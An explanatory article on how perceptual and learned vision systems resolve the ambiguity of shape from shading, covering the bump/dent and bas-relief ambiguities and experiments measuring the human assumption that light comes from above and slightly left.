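# Built-in assumptions about the environment in perceptual and learned systems

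## Why a shaded image does not settle the shape that produced it

Perceptual systems, biological and artificial, take in less information than they need to work out what is in front of them. They make up the shortfall with environmental assumptions, which are things their processing treats as true of their surroundings without checking each time. The best-studied example is that people tend to interpret shading as if the light came from overhead. Researchers have examined this assumption mainly through shape from shading, the recovery of three-dimensional shape from the pattern of light and dark on a surface. Even an excellent eye or camera would need assumptions to recover shape this way, because many different surfaces can produce exactly the same image.

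Most people see a bump when they look at a disc on a grey page that is white at the top edge and darkens evenly to black at the bottom. When they turn the page upside down, they see a dent, although the ink is the same. Häkkinen and Gröhn (2016) describe this reversal in *Turning water into rock* and report that it can also change the material people see. They showed 67 observers a photograph of waves. All 67 recognised water when the photograph was upright, but 37 described a solid material, mostly rock, when it was upside down. Other photographs of waves often failed to produce the effect, so it seems to depend on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

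The discs in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* were printed on flat paper, so "bump" and "dent" are both, strictly speaking, wrong answers. Each disc was 2 cm across, with a gradient from white to black. A flat sheet with graded ink on it fits that image as well as a bump or a dent does. Han, Nishino and Zickler (2025), in *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion*, call this the "postcard" explanation and note that it is available for any still image.

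### The shading equation

The standard analysis starts from a perfectly matte surface, one that scatters light so evenly that a patch of it looks equally bright from every side. Such a surface is called Lambertian, after Johann Heinrich Lambert, who published the relevant law in 1760. Its brightness depends on what fraction of the light it reflects and on how squarely it faces the source:

brightness = reflectance × (surface normal · light direction)

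Reflectance, or albedo, is the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects, from 0 for ideal black to 1 for ideal white. The surface normal is an arrow of length one that points straight out of the patch. The light direction is an arrow of length one that points from the patch towards the source. The dot between them means multiplying the matching components of the two arrows and adding the products, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the patch faces the light squarely and 0 when the patch is edge-on to it. When the sum is negative, the patch faces away from the light and its brightness is zero. The strength of the light is 1 in this equation, and a stronger source would have a proportionally longer light arrow.

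To connect the normal with shape, let x run to the right across the page, y up the page and z out of the page towards the viewer. Write p for the slope of the surface in the x direction and q for its slope in the y direction, so that a positive q means the surface comes towards the viewer as one moves up the page. Horn (1989), in *Height and Gradient from Shading*, derives the normal from these slopes: it points along (−p, −q, 1), and dividing by √(p² + q² + 1) brings its length to one. For reflectance ρ and light direction (a, b, c) the equation becomes

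brightness = ρ (−pa − qb + c) / √(p² + q² + 1)

Each point in the image provides one number, its brightness. That brightness depends on the surface's slope in two directions, its reflectance and the direction of the light, all of which may be unknown.

### The bump and the dent

In one example, a round bump of reflectance 1 has flanks with a slope of 0.5, and the light is above and in front of it, in the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). On the upper flank, the surface falls away toward the top of the page, so q is −0.5 and the normal is (0, 0.447, 0.894). The brightness there is 0.6 × 0.447 + 0.8 × 0.894 = 0.984. On the lower flank, q is +0.5, so the y component of the normal changes sign and the brightness drops to 0.447. The flat top has a brightness of 0.8.

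Suppose we replace the bump with a dent of the same depth and move the light below it, to (0, −0.6, 0.8). The dent's upper flank slopes the opposite way from the bump's, so its normal leans down the page, towards the new light.

| Place | Normal of the bump | Normal of the dent | Brightness of the bump, light from above | Brightness of the dent, light from below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper flank | (0, 0.447, 0.894) | (0, −0.447, 0.894) | 0.984 | 0.984 |
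| Centre | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Lower flank | (0, −0.447, 0.894) | (0, 0.447, 0.894) | 0.447 | 0.447 |

The match holds for every surface that obeys the equation. If both slopes, p and q, change sign, and the two sideways components of the light, a and b, do too, then the products pa and qb keep their values. The square root also keeps its value because it contains only squares, so the image is the same at every point. This is the bump/dent ambiguity. Langer and Bülthoff (2000), in *A prior for global convexity in local shape from shading*, trace its discussion back to a paper of 1786 and give the example of a valley lit from the right, which looks like a hill lit from the left. If the light comes from directly behind the viewer, a and b are zero, so a bump and a dent look alike without any change in the light.

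Each shaded part of a picture can be read as a bump or a dent independently of the others, so four shaded discs allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) note in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* that people who look at a whole picture of this kind see only two of the sixteen, and they attribute this to an expectation that light comes from roughly the same direction everywhere. Scientific American describes a version in which the discs are shaded from left to right, and a viewer can make the "eggs" and "cavities" change places by imagining the light on the other side. When the shading runs up and down the page, people's preference for overhead light determines which of the two they see.

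### Knowing the light is not enough

Even when the direction of the light is known, a shaded image does not settle the shape. A brightness value fixes only the angle between the surface normal and the light, and the normals at that angle form a cone around the light's direction. With the light at (0, 0.6, 0.8), a patch that faces the viewer has brightness 0.8. A very steep patch with normal (0, 0.96, 0.28) has brightness 0.576 + 0.224, which is also 0.8. Oharazawa, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) describe this cone in *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading*, and they say the full problem, with one view and unknown light, is still an open challenge.

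Neighbouring patches must join into a continuous surface, which rules out most combinations of normals but still leaves room for large errors. Ady Ecker and A. D. Jepson computed surfaces that render to the same image under one fixed light direction, then had some of them 3D-printed. The University of Toronto's *Shape from Shading* page shows the printed objects appearing to have one shape under the chosen light, then a hand turning them to reveal a very different one. The illusion doesn't rely on paint. The viewer's visual system settles on an incorrect surface that fits the shading.

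### The bas-relief ambiguity

The bump/dent ambiguity is one member of a larger family. Sculptors have long carved bas-reliefs, scenes in shallow stone that look fully rounded from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, illustrate them with a pair of marble reliefs that rise only 5 cm from their background, and they prove that the illusion is built into shading itself. Let f(x, y) be the height of a matte surface. Replace it with

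λ f(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ squashes or stretches the relief and μ and ν tilt it. For every such change there is a matching change of reflectance and of lighting after which the new surface gives exactly the same image as the old one.

The bump from the table can be half as high and still produce the same brightnesses if the lighting and the reflectance of its flanks also change. With λ = 0.5 and no tilt, the flanks have a slope of 0.25. If the light then rises from about 37 to about 56 degrees above the line of sight and becomes 1.44 times as strong, and the flanks darken to a reflectance of 0.92, the upper flank again has brightness 0.984, the top 0.8 and the lower flank 0.447. Setting λ to −1 gives the bump/dent flip, the only case apart from no change at all in which every surface can keep its original reflectance.

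More pictures from the same viewpoint do not help much, because the equality holds for any number of distant lights. A viewer could watch the sun cross the sky and still be unable to tell the relief from a flattened version of it. However, Belhumeur and colleagues show that, given at least three images under different lights and a surface of constant or known reflectance, only the flip remains ambiguous. Small head movements do not help either, at least when the object is far enough away for perspective to be negligible. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Belhumeur and colleagues turned a digital scan of a human head by 5 degrees and obtained nearly the same image from a flattened head turned by 7 degrees and an elongated one turned by 3.5. A large movement, such as walking round to the side of a relief, does expose the difference.

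### How far the proofs reach

These results rest on idealisations. Koenderink, van Doorn and Pont (2012), in *Shading, a View from the Inside*, list the usual ones: smooth, opaque, perfectly matte surfaces with uniform properties, light that bounces only once, a distant source, and no part of the surface blocking the source from another. The analysis also assumes a distant viewer. The bas-relief result does not need uniform reflectance, since it changes the surface's reflectance along with its shape. For positive λ it holds even with cast shadows, because the shadows of the two surfaces fall in the same places. The bump/dent flip does require that there are no cast shadows, because a bump throws its shadow onto the ground beyond it while the rim of a dent throws one into the hollow, so a visible cast shadow can tell them apart.

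Real scenes violate all of these conditions to some degree, so a real photograph can contain more information than the proofs allow for. Glossy highlights and light that bounces between parts of a surface both depend on the true relief, though Belhumeur and colleagues doubt that human observers can make enough use of either. Dropping the assumption of an ideal matte surface does not remove the ambiguity either. Horn discusses the dark plains of the Moon, whose brightness, seen from a great distance, depends only on the slope in the sun's direction. Adding any set of ridges and furrows parallel to that direction would leave the image unchanged.

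Horn says that recovering shape from shading typically has no unique solution without additional constraint. He argues that the problem is well posed when there are boundary conditions, such as the known height of the surface around its edge, or when the image contains singular points, where brightness alone fixes the surface's orientation. Given proper boundary conditions and a noise-free synthetic image, his procedure recovered a steep ravine on Mount Washington exactly. It also started from a known relation between orientation and brightness, which includes the position of the light.

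Human judgements fit the mathematics fairly well. Belhumeur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated the surface orientation at about 300 points in pictures of sculptures. The participants got the overall shape right but consistently misjudged the depth and slant of the relief. Koenderink and colleagues report that when observers disagree about the relief in a picture, or when one observer's settings change over time, the difference is largely a stretch in depth plus a tilt. The stretch and tilt correspond to λ, μ and ν, the quantities that shading leaves open. Koenderink and colleagues warn against concluding that the brain solves the physicist's equation, which in their view describes the stimulus and not what the observer does with it.

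### What selects the shape

Shading still narrows down the possible shapes. In *A Lighting-Invariant Point Processor for Shading*, Heal, Wang and colleagues worked out what one can learn about shape from the brightness at a single image point and the way it changes nearby, when the light is unknown. They describe the shape near the point with five numbers, two for slope and three for curvature. The image confines those numbers to a two-dimensional set. This excludes the vast majority of conceivable shapes but leaves infinitely many, and the set also contains the depth-reversed version of every shape in it.

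Choosing among the shapes consistent with an image requires something besides the image, which Belhumeur and colleagues identify as knowledge or assumptions about the shape, the reflectance, or the direction or strength of the light. Kunsberg and Zucker (2013), in *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading*, state that the reconstructed shape depends on the assumed light direction.

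Instead of relying on an assumption, a system can use another cue to resolve the ambiguity in shading. A cue is a feature of the sensory input that carries information about the scene, such as a cast shadow, an object's outline, or the way its image shifts as it turns. Shading is also a cue, but an incomplete one. Unlike a cue, an assumption stays the same from scene to scene, whether or not it is true. An experimenter can therefore test which one a system is using by building a scene in which the assumption is false and the cues are correct.

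Langer and Bülthoff tested whether people assume that objects bulge outwards. Earlier researchers had found that the hollow mould of a potato looks like a solid potato, but the mould's closed outline might have been a misleading cue. So Langer and Bülthoff rendered bumpy surfaces that were either bulging or hollow overall, with outlines, shadows and perspective that correctly showed which. They asked eight observers whether marked points lay on hills or in valleys. Observers who used those cues should have done equally well on both kinds of surface. The eight observers did better on the bulging ones, and their overall accuracy was 47 per cent, close to guessing, which suggests that they relied on the assumption and ignored the cues.

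Many papers, including Langer and Bülthoff's, call any such assumption a "prior". The word has a stricter meaning in Bayesian models, which treat perception as reasoning with probabilities. In these models, the prior is the probability of a state of the world before the input is considered. The likelihood is how probable the input would be if that state held, and the posterior is the probability of the state after the input is considered. To calculate the posterior, the model multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate state and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A prior can cover a range of possibilities. For example, the model in *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* spreads probability over all directions of light, with a broad peak almost overhead.

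Suppose a system assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to light from above and 0.2 to light from below, and treats bumps and dents as equally common. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below are equally likely to produce the image of the disc, and the other two combinations cannot produce it. The posterior probability of a bump is therefore 0.8, the same as the prior for light from above. Now suppose the image also shows the shadow of a nearby post, and this shadow is eight times as probable with light from below as with light from above. If the system uses this cue, the odds on a bump fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 2 to 1 against, and the posterior drops to about 0.33, so a strong enough cue can overturn the assumption that light comes from above.

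The same vocabulary applies to learned systems, which are computer programs built from a large set of examples instead of rules written out one by one. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The training conditions are the circumstances in which the designers collected or generated those examples, and the deployment conditions are the circumstances in which the finished system is used. Han, Zickler and Nishino, for instance, trained their model of shape from shading on about 8,000 synthetic images of matte objects, with light from random directions and no cast shadows, but a user could give such a model a photograph full of shadows. Any regularities the training images share can become environmental assumptions in the finished system without anyone having chosen them. Oharazawa and colleagues caution that models trained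 to recover depth from single images may struggle when a scene differs significantly from the training data.

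## The assumption that light comes from above and how it is measured

People immediately see a shaded disc on a blank page as a bump or a dent, even though the page shows no light source. In 1786 the American astronomer David Rittenhouse explained cases of reversed relief, where hollows look like bumps, by where the viewer takes the light to be. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* quotes his remark that a person entering a room perceives "at a single glance, whence the light comes". He thought this impression affects later judgements even after the person is no longer aware of having noticed the light. On this account, viewers pick up the light's position from the room around them.

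Viewers' standing expectation of overhead light applies even when the surroundings give no information about where the light is. The psychologists Reichel and Todd cite the Scottish physicist David Brewster's 1826 work on reversed relief in connection with this expectation. They also explain why turning a picture upside down reverses its apparent relief. Under an overhead light the bright parts must face up, so when the picture is turned, the viewer has to see the depth reversed to keep the light overhead.

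### How many lights, and where

V. S. Ramachandran concluded in 1988 that viewers assume a single light for all the discs in a display. This fits the finding that people see only two of the sixteen possible readings of four shaded discs. *Visual perception and natural illumination* (Murray and Adams, 2019) reviews later work that limits the claim. Ostrovsky and colleagues found that observers are poor at noticing large inconsistencies in lighting between the objects in a scene. Wilder and colleagues found that people could judge the shape of an undulating surface while the direction of the light changed rapidly from place to place, although they could not detect the changes. People therefore seem to assume a single light by default in simple displays, but they can judge shape without that assumption in richer ones.

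Two angles describe the direction of the light. The first is the light's position around an imaginary clock face on the page, with 12 o'clock for light from directly above. The second is the angle between the light and the viewer's line of sight, which is 0 degrees when the light shines from the viewer's position and 90 degrees when it shines parallel to the page. Most experiments have measured only the first angle. For a real scene with a sky, walls and several lamps, Murray and Adams define the direction of the light as the direction a small flat patch would have to face to receive the most light.

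### Bump-or-dent judgements

The more direct method is to show someone a shaded disc, ask whether it is a bump or a dent, and repeat the question with the shading turned to many different angles. The experimenter then plots the percentage of "bump" answers against the direction the light would have to come from if the disc were a bump. The percentage is high when that direction is near the top of the page and low when it is near the bottom, so the plot crosses 50 per cent twice. The midpoint between the two crossings is the estimate of the assumed light direction. For example, if a person's answers switch at 65 degrees to the right of vertical and at 115 degrees to the left, the midpoint is 25 degrees to the left.

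The midpoint is a single number, but a person need not assume a single direction. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009), in *Where is the light?*, used the same kind of judgement to estimate an observer's whole prior over directions around the clock. In their model, which builds on the bump/dent ambiguity, the observer answers "bump" when

P(bump) × P(light from direction θ) > P(dent) × P(light from the direction opposite θ)

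Each answer therefore depends on the relative probability of only two light directions, and on how readily the person sees bumps in general. Someone who gives bumps a probability of 0.6, and thinks light from θ is less likely than light from the opposite side by a ratio of 8 to 11, still answers "bump" because 0.6 × 8 is greater than 0.4 × 11. A preference for bumps widens the range of directions that produce "bump" answers. If the prior over light directions is symmetrical about its peak, both ends of the range move outwards by the same amount, so the midpoint does not change.

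Stone and colleagues concluded that every observer has a different prior for the direction of light. Each prior gave some probability to all directions, including below, with a peak above and to the left, so "light comes from above" is shorthand for a strong tendency.

### Searching for the odd disc

In the other main method, viewers look for one disc with reversed shading among many identical ones, without being asked about its shape. Kleffner and Ramachandran (1992), in *On the perception of shape from shading*, found that people took no longer to spot a single bump among dents when there were more discs; the odd disc seemed to "pop out". Discs with left-to-right shading did not produce the effect, although the contrast between light and dark was the same, so the viewers cannot have been relying on contrast alone.

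Sun (1996), in *Three-Dimensional Shape from Shading*, used visual search to measure the direction people assume light comes from. Viewers saw 24 shaded discs and had to say whether one had the opposite shading from the rest, which was true on half the trials. A second pattern, called a mask, then replaced the discs to stop the viewer from examining them. The procedure adjusted the time before the mask based on the viewer's answers until about two-thirds were correct. A shorter time meant an easier search. Sun repeated this for 12 evenly spaced lighting directions around the clock, with six right-handed and six left-handed people. For each person, she fitted a curve to the times and took its lowest point as the preferred direction.

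The preferred direction was, on average, about 25 degrees left of vertical. Viewers also did better when the discs appeared lit from 90 degrees to the left than from 90 degrees to the right. An assumption that light comes from directly overhead doesn't explain this difference, because both directions are equally far from vertical.

Sun argues that the assumed light affects visual search by changing the surface colours viewers see, and that viewers do not pick out the odd shape itself. When they see a patch as a solid object under the expected light, they attribute its dark side to shading and see a single surface colour. Otherwise, the dark side looks like darker paint, so the odd patch stands out as a two-tone item among plain ones.

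She tested this with patterns that looked solid or flat because of small differences between the two eyes' images. With shaded patterns, people found a flat target among solid ones more easily than a solid target among flat ones. With wire-frame outlines, which have no shading to explain away, they found the solid target more easily. If she is right, search times reflect the assumed light indirectly, through its effect on the apparent colour of the surface.

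### The bias to the left

*Where is the sun?* (Sun and Perona, 1998) reported the leftward bias and a strong correlation between handedness and preferred lighting. *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* gives the averages from the search experiment and results from other tasks. The table also includes the thesis and a later experiment from *Gravity-dependent change in the ‘light-from-above’ prior* (Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff, 2018).

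| Task | People | Assumed light, degrees left of vertical | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an odd disc | 6 right-handers and 6 left-handers | about 25 | Sun |
| Search for an odd disc | Right-handers | 23.3 | *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* |
| Search for an odd disc | Left-handers | 7.9 | *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* |
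| Judging the depth of an ambiguous figure | Not divided by handedness | 26.1 | *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* |
| Measurement of lighting bias | First language English | 29.79 | *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* |
| Measurement of lighting bias | First language Hebrew | 8.16 | *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* |
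| Bump-or-dent judgement, lying on the back | 7 men | 31.9 | Barnett-Cowan and colleagues |

Search and shape judgements give similar figures, so the bias is unlikely to come from one procedure. Its cause is less clear. In Sun's experiment all the right-handers preferred light from the left, but so did most of the left-handers, so handedness alone does not determine the direction. Sun favours an explanation from experience. Right-handed people put a desk lamp on the left so that the writing hand doesn't cast a shadow on the page, and classrooms often have windows on the left for the same reason. Left-handers grow up in rooms arranged for right-handers, so they would experience a mixture of light from both sides. Sun also considered which half of the brain dominates in spatial tasks, but only two of her 12 participants showed left-brain dominance, and they preferred opposite sides. The difference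 between English and Hebrew speakers points to reading direction, another of the causes she proposed.

Sun also had two people who did not know the purpose of the study classify the lighting in 225 paintings from the Louvre, the Prado and the Norton Simon Museum. They judged 77 per cent to be lit from the left, most often at 30 to 60 degrees from vertical. Sun and Perona describe the same preference in art spanning two millennia. But right-handed painters, like right-handed writers, have a practical reason to work with a window on the left, so the paintings could reflect how studios were arranged as well as what looked natural to the artist.

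### Whether shading needs attention

The search results persuaded many researchers that people process shading before they pay attention to any particular object. Sun, for instance, reported that viewers could discriminate suitable patterns in about 80 milliseconds, however many there were. Matthews, Mills and Sapir (2025) question this inference in *Three-dimensional shape from shading is modulated by top-down attention*. They point out that faces also pop out of a crowd, which depends on a well-studied, high-level process of recognising the face as a whole. An easy search therefore does not prove that only early, automatic processing is involved.

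For one experiment, researchers recruited 45 psychology students and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The students saw a snowflake figure made of grey lines, followed by a set of coloured boxes. In one condition they ignored the snowflake and searched the boxes for a red one, and in the other they attended to the snowflake. One version of the figure had bright edges at the top or the bottom, so that it looked like a bump or a dent. The other version arranged the same three greys so that they suggested no stable depth.

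The figure with apparent depth produced a larger N1, an early wave in the recording, whether or not the students were attending to it. It produced a larger N2, a later wave, only when they were. Matthews and colleagues conclude that an early stage registers depth without attention and that a later stage, which requires attention, identifies the shape. The N2 result is hard to reconcile with the view that shape from shading is wholly automatic. The N1 result is harder to interpret, because the two figures differed in the arrangement of their lines as well as in apparent depth.

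The experiment compared solid-looking figures with flat ones, so it does not show when the assumed direction of the light has its effect. Matthews and colleagues cite earlier studies that address this more directly. One found that activity over the back of the head matched the leftward bias about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A brain-imaging study linked changes in lighting to early visual areas and changes in perceived shape to the intraparietal sulcus, which comes later in visual processing. The assumption about light may therefore operate early and without attention, even though seeing a definite bump or dent does not.

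### Above relative to what

When a person stands upright, "up" is the same direction relative to the eyes, the head and gravity. When the person leans, these directions differ. A simple demonstration uses a disc that is bright on the left and dark on the right. To an upright viewer, its shape is ambiguous. If the viewer tilts their head to the left, the bright side is towards the top of the head and the disc looks like a bump. If they tilt it to the right, the disc looks like a dent. The direction of gravity hasn't changed, so the assumed direction of the light must have moved with the head or the eyes.

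Matthews and colleagues describe an experiment in which observers' heads were at 90 degrees and their perceptions followed the orientation of the image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Wendy Adams (2008) compared two tasks with the head upright and at 60 degrees to either side. The assumed direction of light followed the retina in visual search, but gravity also influenced judgements of shape. Age may matter too. *Factors that determine depth perception of trapezoids, windsurfers, runways* summarises earlier work in which 4-year-olds relied on head position more than on gravity, 7-year-olds used the two about equally, and adults relied mainly on the retina.

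Barnett-Cowan and colleagues tested a much wider range of postures by strapping seven men aged 21 to 30 into a seat on the end of an industrial robot arm. The arm tilted each man sideways to 12 positions, 30 degrees apart, around a full circle that included upside down. The men also did the task lying on their backs. They looked with one eye through a round opening in a dark room, so they could not see walls or furniture that might show which way was up. On each trial, a disc appeared for 1.5 seconds with six others around it, and the man judged whether it was a bump or a dent. The shading took 24 directions, 15 degrees apart. Each direction came up six times in each position, which made 1,728 trials per person for the 12 tilts alone.

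When a person lies on his back, gravity pulls from the front of the head to the back, not toward the top, bottom or either side. People in this position assumed on average that light came from 31.9 degrees to the left of the top of the head, with a standard error of 8.7 degrees. The leftward bias therefore does not require gravity and seems to come mostly from the head or the eyes.

The sideways tilts showed that gravity has some effect. Relative to the head, the average direction of the assumed light varied between 20 and 32 degrees to the left, depending on posture. This variation was statistically reliable but small, given that the body had turned through a full circle. An upside-down observer still expected light from near the top of his head, which pointed towards the floor.

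Part of the change could come from the eyes, which roll slightly in their sockets against a tilt of the head. Barnett-Cowan and colleagues took the size of this roll from earlier research, as at most 5.4 degrees. On its own it accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the averages. They then added a term for the utricle and the saccule, two organs in the inner ear that respond to gravity. The utricle's signal varies with the sine of the head's tilt, φ, and the saccule's with the cosine. The model multiplies the two signals and adds the result to the roll of the eyes:

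change in assumed light = −0.52 × 14.7° × sin φ × cos φ − 0.48 × 5.4° × sin φ

At a tilt of 60 degrees, the formula's two terms are about −3.3 and −2.2 degrees, and their unrounded sum is a shift of about 5.6 degrees back towards gravitational up. An assumption tied wholly to gravity would have shifted by the full 60 degrees. At 150 degrees, close to upside down, the inner-ear term changes sign and the total shift is about 2 degrees away from gravitational up. The combined model accounted for 94 per cent of the variation.

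That close fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it may seem, because the model has two adjustable numbers and describes only 12 averages, one of which is zero by construction because every change is measured relative to upright. Since sin φ × cos φ is half of sin 2φ, the same formula also describes any influence that goes through two cycles for each full turn of the body. Barnett-Cowan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that one can infer little about the physiology from the data alone. They prefer the inner-ear account because other research has found signals that multiply in this way. The size of the gravity effect is also uncertain, because the study had only seven participants, all young men, whose leftward biases differed widely. The finding that the assumed light mostly turns with the head is better supported, since several other experiments agree with it.

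### How high the light is

Rotating a shaded disc cannot show how far above the line of sight people expect the light to be. In *The perception of shape, lighting, and material properties in images*, O'Shea (2012) used people's errors to study this, reasoning that they should judge a surface most accurately when the light in the picture is where they assume it to be.

Three people looked at computer images of irregular, bumpy objects through an opening that hid the objects' outlines. At a marked point, they turned a small needle on a circular base until it seemed to stand at right angles to the surface. The light came from 13 positions, ranging from 66 degrees below the line of sight to 66 degrees above it, always 12 degrees to the left of vertical. Each person completed 1,170 trials. Errors were largest with the light below and smallest when it was 20 to 30 degrees above the line of sight.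 All three people did best with the light between 11 and 44 degrees above it. O'Shea, Agrawala and Banks (2010), in *The influence of shape cues on the perception of lighting direction*, had asked people about the lighting itself and, from their answers, estimated a prior that peaks at 30 degrees from the line of sight.

The thesis experiment provides good evidence that people assume light from above, because a light 22 degrees below the line of sight gives shading about as informative as one 22 degrees above. It provides weaker evidence about the exact angle, because very high lights leave more of a surface in complete darkness, which makes the task harder whatever people assume. O'Shea removed the 14 per cent of trials in which the needle stood in a completely dark area, and the pattern stayed much the same, though errors with the highest lights fell slightly. He also notes that some lighting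 directions may reveal more than others about certain surfaces, and that the images had no cast shadows.

An angle of 20 to 30 degrees is lower than the phrase "light from above" suggests. For someone looking straight ahead at a wall, the light would be behind and moderately above them, closer to their position than to a lamp directly over the object.

### How often the assumption is true

Murray and Adams report that light in natural scenes tends strongly to come from above, and that brightness tends to increase with height. They give no figure for how often the assumption holds. Natural light is also more spread out than the light in many experiments. On a cloudy day it arrives from the whole sky, so surfaces facing different ways differ less in brightness and shading is a weaker cue.

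Expecting one consistent light is often reasonable outdoors. Mury and colleagues, whose measurements Murray and Adams review, found that the broad pattern of light, including its main direction, is fairly stable across a scene. But it can change abruptly, as in a sunny forest, where gaps in the leaves let the sun through in some places and not others.

People usually hold their heads roughly upright, so defining "above" relative to the head gives nearly the same answer as defining it relative to gravity. The head-based assumption is wrong when someone lies on one side under a ceiling lamp, because the light then comes from the side of the head.

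Sunlight comes from above, but it matches the estimated height of 20 to 30 degrees above the line of sight only at certain hours and when the viewer faces a certain way. At the latitude of London, the noon sun is about 62 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 15 degrees at midwinter. If a person looks horizontally with the sun directly behind them, the light is at that same angle above their line of sight. If they turn to face the sun, the light comes from beyond the object, and the side they see is mostly in shade.

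Nothing comparable outdoors supports the leftward bias, because people turn freely and are as likely to have the sun on their right as on their left. Sun and Perona suggest that the bias reflects where people prefer the light to be more than where it is. Indoors, ceiling lamps fit the assumption that light comes from above, but windows and desk lamps often light things from the side. Sun's explanation of the bias requires these side lights to be on the left more often than on the right. This is plausible for right-handed people at their desks, but confirming it would require measurements of real rooms.

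## How the assumption is weighed against evidence in the scene

An assumption about light favours a particular direction, and its weight is the amount of contrary evidence needed to overturn it. Experiments with shaded discs measure the direction well but reveal little about the weight, because a disc on a blank page gives no evidence about the light. Even a slight preference for overhead light can therefore settle what the viewer sees. Two people might both see a bump every time, but if a lamp appeared below the page, one might immediately see a dent while the other still saw a bump.

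### A worked example

Bayesian models can express the weight of an assumption as odds. If bumps and dents are equally common, a prior of 0.8 for light from above gives odds of 4 to 1 that a disc bright at the top is a bump. If the scene also contains a glow on a nearby wall that is six times as likely under light from below as under light from above, the odds fall to 4 / 6, or about 0.67. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of a bump, 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.4. A dent, with a probability of 0.6, is therefore the better interpretation.

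With a prior of 0.8 that light comes from above, a cue changes which interpretation is more probable only if it is more than four times as likely under light from below as under light from above. A prior of 0.95 also favors light from above, but at odds of 19 to 1, so the same glow still leaves a bump as the more probable interpretation. The table gives the probability of a bump for three priors.

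| Prior for light from above | No lighting cue | Cue 6 times likelier under light from below | Cue 20 times likelier under light from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Lighting cues can also indicate that light comes from the side. One standard way to combine them with an assumption is to represent each as an arrow pointing to where the light seems to be. The arrow is longer when the source of information narrows down the direction more sharply. The best estimate lies along the sum of the arrows. If the assumption's arrow points up with length 1 and the cue's arrow points right with length 4, the estimate is 76 degrees to the right of vertical. If the arrows have equal lengths, it is 45 degrees. An experimenter who knows the cue's direction can therefore calculate the assumption's weight from how far it shifts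 the estimate towards vertical.

### When the scene shows where the light is

Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, studied how people see shape when the lighting cues in an image contradict this assumption. They found that the visual system settles on a weighted compromise between the assumed direction and the direction the cues indicate. The compromise fitted a maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the direction that best accounts for all the information, given how reliable each part is. The assumption received so little weight that lighting cues people could barely perceive were enough to override it. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people rely heavily on lighting cues to recover shape and that the assumption plays a much smaller part than earlier researchers had thought.

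Their conclusion is compatible with the strong effects in disc experiments, since those displays contain almost nothing that could compete with the assumption. But the visual system may not always combine information so efficiently. *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients* reports evidence against the maximum-likelihood rule from cases where shading conflicts with binocular disparity, the small differences between the two eyes' images.

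A lamp in the room can also affect how people see a picture. In *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, Michael Proulx showed people printed discs and asked whether each was a bump or a dent, without mentioning the light. He scored an answer as 1 if it fitted light from above and 0 if it fitted light from below. Five people who saw the discs under overhead lighting averaged 1.0, while 14 others who saw them in a dark room with a 30-watt bulb below the page averaged 0.48.

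The bulb might have changed the image itself by lighting the grain of the paper from below. Proulx therefore tested nine more people with a board blocking the direct beam from the bulb to the discs. Their average was 0.35, not reliably different from the result without the board, so the grain of the paper is an unlikely explanation.

Individuals were split in a way the averages don't show. The answers of six of the 14 people followed the unobstructed bulb, and the bulb was the main influence on seven of the nine people in the board condition. Such a split would be expected if people give the assumption different weights, because a disc that is bright at the top can look like a bump or a dent but not like something in between. But the groups were small, and Proulx tested the scores against 1.0, the highest possible value, so any answers that departed from overhead light counted towards an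 effect. The experiment shows that a real lamp can influence some people, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

Proulx also describes a 1983 experiment by Berbaum, Bever and Chung with a real muffin pan. The light came from below, but mirrors made it appear to come from above. People saw the shape that fitted the light direction they remembered, even when the shadows of sticks placed on the pan revealed the true direction. The remembered direction outweighed the shadows, so a cue can be visible and still have little influence.

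### Assumptions about shape and viewpoint

Viewers also rely on assumptions that have nothing to do with light. Solid objects bulge outwards overall, which makes convex patches of surface more common than hollow ones. People also look down on floors and the ground more often than they look up at ceilings. Langer and Bülthoff, whose first experiment revealed the preference for bulging surfaces, ran a second one with 12 new observers to compare all three assumptions. They turned the surfaces so that one half faced upwards like a floor and the other half faced downwards like a ceiling. The observers again judged whether marked points lay on hills or in valleys. Langer and Bülthoff summarised the results with the formula

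proportion correct = 0.51 + 0.10 L + 0.13 G + 0.11 V

L, G and V stand for the assumptions about the light, the overall shape and the viewpoint. Each equals +1 when its assumption is true of the picture and −1 when it is false. The formula gives 85 per cent correct when all three assumptions are true, 65 per cent when only the one about light is false, and 17 per cent, far worse than guessing, when all three are false.

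The three assumptions had roughly equal strength in this task, but they may not elsewhere, because the light in these pictures was only about 12 degrees from the line of sight. A light further above or below the viewer would have produced stronger shading and might have given the assumption about light more influence.

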